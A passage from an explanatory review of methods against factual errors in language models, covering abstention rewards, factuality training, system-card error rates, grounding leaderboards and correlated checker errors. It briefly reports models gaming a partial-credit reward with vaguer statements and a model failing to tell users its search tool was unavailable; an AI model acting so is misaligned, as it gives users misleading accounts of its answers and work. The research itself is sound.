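Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues published in 2024, trains the model to judge evidence as it writes, whereas a separate checker sees the draft only afterward. The model produces special markers along with its answer. One kind triggers a search, and others rate whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the text. Masimov and colleagues point out that when a system searches and writes in one pass, it can be hard to tell whether the search or the writing caused a wrong answer.

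*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model to check a draft against its own knowledge and then either answer or abstain. Some of the training drafts have to be wrong so that the model can learn to catch errors, but training on them could also teach it the falsehoods. The method therefore trains the model to write the checks but not the false drafts.

Systems that search for themselves also need to learn when to stop and abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward that depends on the difficulty of the question:

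reward for abstaining = (1 − p) − penalty

Here p is the estimated chance that the agent's answer would be right. If p is 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.8 before any penalty, while the average reward for answering is 0.2. If p is 0.8, the two rewards swap. The agent therefore does better by abstaining whenever p is below one half. The penalty applies when the agent abstains on more questions in a training batch than the estimates justify.

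A threshold of one half may be too low for medical questions. *TIAR* (2026) describes an alternative in which the user sets a risk level t and abstaining earns a reward of 2t − 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is greater than t. A user could set t at 0.9 for a drug dose and 0.5 for a trivia question. TIAR's own method adjusts to the difficulty of each question and doesn't need a risk level from the user.

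Training a model to abstain can also prevent many right answers. In the *Minecraft* test by Thakur and colleagues, Trust-Align 3B attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions.

### Rewards for answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used retrieved text to train a model instead of to check its answers in use. During training, Qwen3-8B answered requests that people had sent to chatbots, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each response with web pages on the subject. A response earned one point if the pages contradicted nothing in it and zero otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scored higher than a long answer with one wrong date.

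The table shows error rates before and after training. The model answered all the test questions without retrieval. The first two tests count claims that reference text did not support, and the other two count wrong answers.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 76.2% | 45.8% |
| WildHallucinations, descriptions of people and things | 47.6% | 29.2% |
| PopQA, short factual questions | 71.2% | 26.8% |
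| GPQA, difficult science questions | 50.0% | 28.3% |

The model lost few correct answers. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the PopQA questions, mostly ones it would have answered incorrectly. The published rates imply that training removed about 44 wrong answers and two right ones per 100 PopQA questions, and about 22 wrong answers and five right ones per 100 GPQA questions. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

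An all-or-nothing reward worked better than partial credit. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the model for the percentage of claims that the pages supported, it wrote safer, more general statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a language-model judge prefers its responses, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9%. Rewarding only general quality, as rated by a language model, increased unsupported claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a model can avoid errors by writing almost nothing, so the team also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior.

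This is strong evidence that training can reduce errors, partly because different models judged the responses in training and in the tests. It is weaker evidence about RAG, because the tests did not measure whether the model would stay with documents in its input. Almost half the claims in its biographies also still lacked support. Developers also have to choose how often a model should abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

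### Current models with and without search

Larger commercial models make far fewer errors on similar tests, and search reduces them further. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) includes results for gpt-5-thinking on long factual answers. The table includes the rates OpenAI measured both with and without web browsing.

| Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
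| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search helped most with biographies, probably because they contain many details that appear rarely in training text.

Error rates were higher on prompts from real use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Its responses averaged 7.2 correct claims each, so there was roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses. For the older o3 model, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major error.

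The benefit of search depends on what people ask. In a test of three commercial products, do Rosario and colleagues found a much larger benefit, but their store nearly always held the answer, so the test shows what retrieval can achieve under favorable conditions.

OpenAI's newer reports compare models with one another and do not isolate the effect of search. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. One set came from conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models, and this selection favors a new model. But the reduction was about the same on medical, legal and financial prompts, so this bias probably does not explain all of it.

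OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged. In one of its tests, the model needs to search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to tell the user this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Telling the user matters for RAG because an answer from memory can look the same as one from a successful search.

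### Leaderboards for grounded writing

Public leaderboards test only whether a model adds claims that its source text doesn't support. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, gives each model a set of articles to summarize and scores how well the summaries agree with them. Its newer set is harder, to better distinguish between the strongest models. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

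Such a leaderboard does not test whether the articles are true, or how the model behaves when the search finds nothing useful.

The ranking also depends on how accurate the scoring software is. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduced FaithJudge because existing detectors had too many limitations. FaithJudge is a language model that judges text with the help of hallucination examples labeled by people. Its leaderboard covers question answering and text written from structured data as well as summaries.

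Mohammadi's pilot study showed that a better judge can change a model's measured error rate without changing the model's output. Similarly, a more accurate checker inside a product reduces the errors users see only if the system acts on the checker's verdicts and revises the text correctly. In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues found 59 distinct errors after grouping repeated flags of the same claim, and revision fully corrected 38 of them.

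### When the checker makes the same mistake

*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) gives two reasons a checker can miss an error. The model that wrote the answer may also check it and repeat its own mistake, or the checker may rely on a single search that misses important evidence.

Asking the model to check itself in a fresh context solves only part of the first problem. In Chain-of-Verification, the model answers questions about its draft separately, so that the draft's wording influences the answers less. But *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* notes that the answers still come from the same learned knowledge. If the model wrongly learned that the library closes at 6, it may give that time in both the draft and the check.

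A second model helps, but less than its accuracy alone would suggest. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts using the same passages. It confirmed 82% of the real errors that the first checker had flagged. But based on the physician's review, it seems to have caught only about a third of the errors that the first checker had missed. It also repeated 113 of the first checker's 235 false alarms.

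Suppose the first checker misses 20% of errors. If the second caught 82% of those, 3.6% of all errors would get past both. If it caught a third, about 13% would. The estimate of a third comes from five errors, so it is very uncertain, but it suggests that the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. Both checkers were OpenAI models, and GPT-5.4 had also written the answers. A checker from another company might make fewer of the same mistakes, though the study did not test one.

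Even a very different checker will fail if it reads the same false source, such as a web page with last year's opening hours. It needs a second source that did not copy from the first, or a date showing that the page is old. A checker also needs to know which version of a source applies, as with the 37 cardiology claims that matched a different edition of a guideline.

People can catch errors that models share, but they can't review everything, so disagreement between checkers can help them decide what to review. In the cardiology study, 3 of 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 that it did not dispute. At those rates, a reviewer who read only the disputed claims would see about 37 of every 1,000 accepted claims and find 10 of the 32 errors. To catch some of the rest, reviewers of high-stakes answers should also check a random sample of the claims on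 which the models agree.
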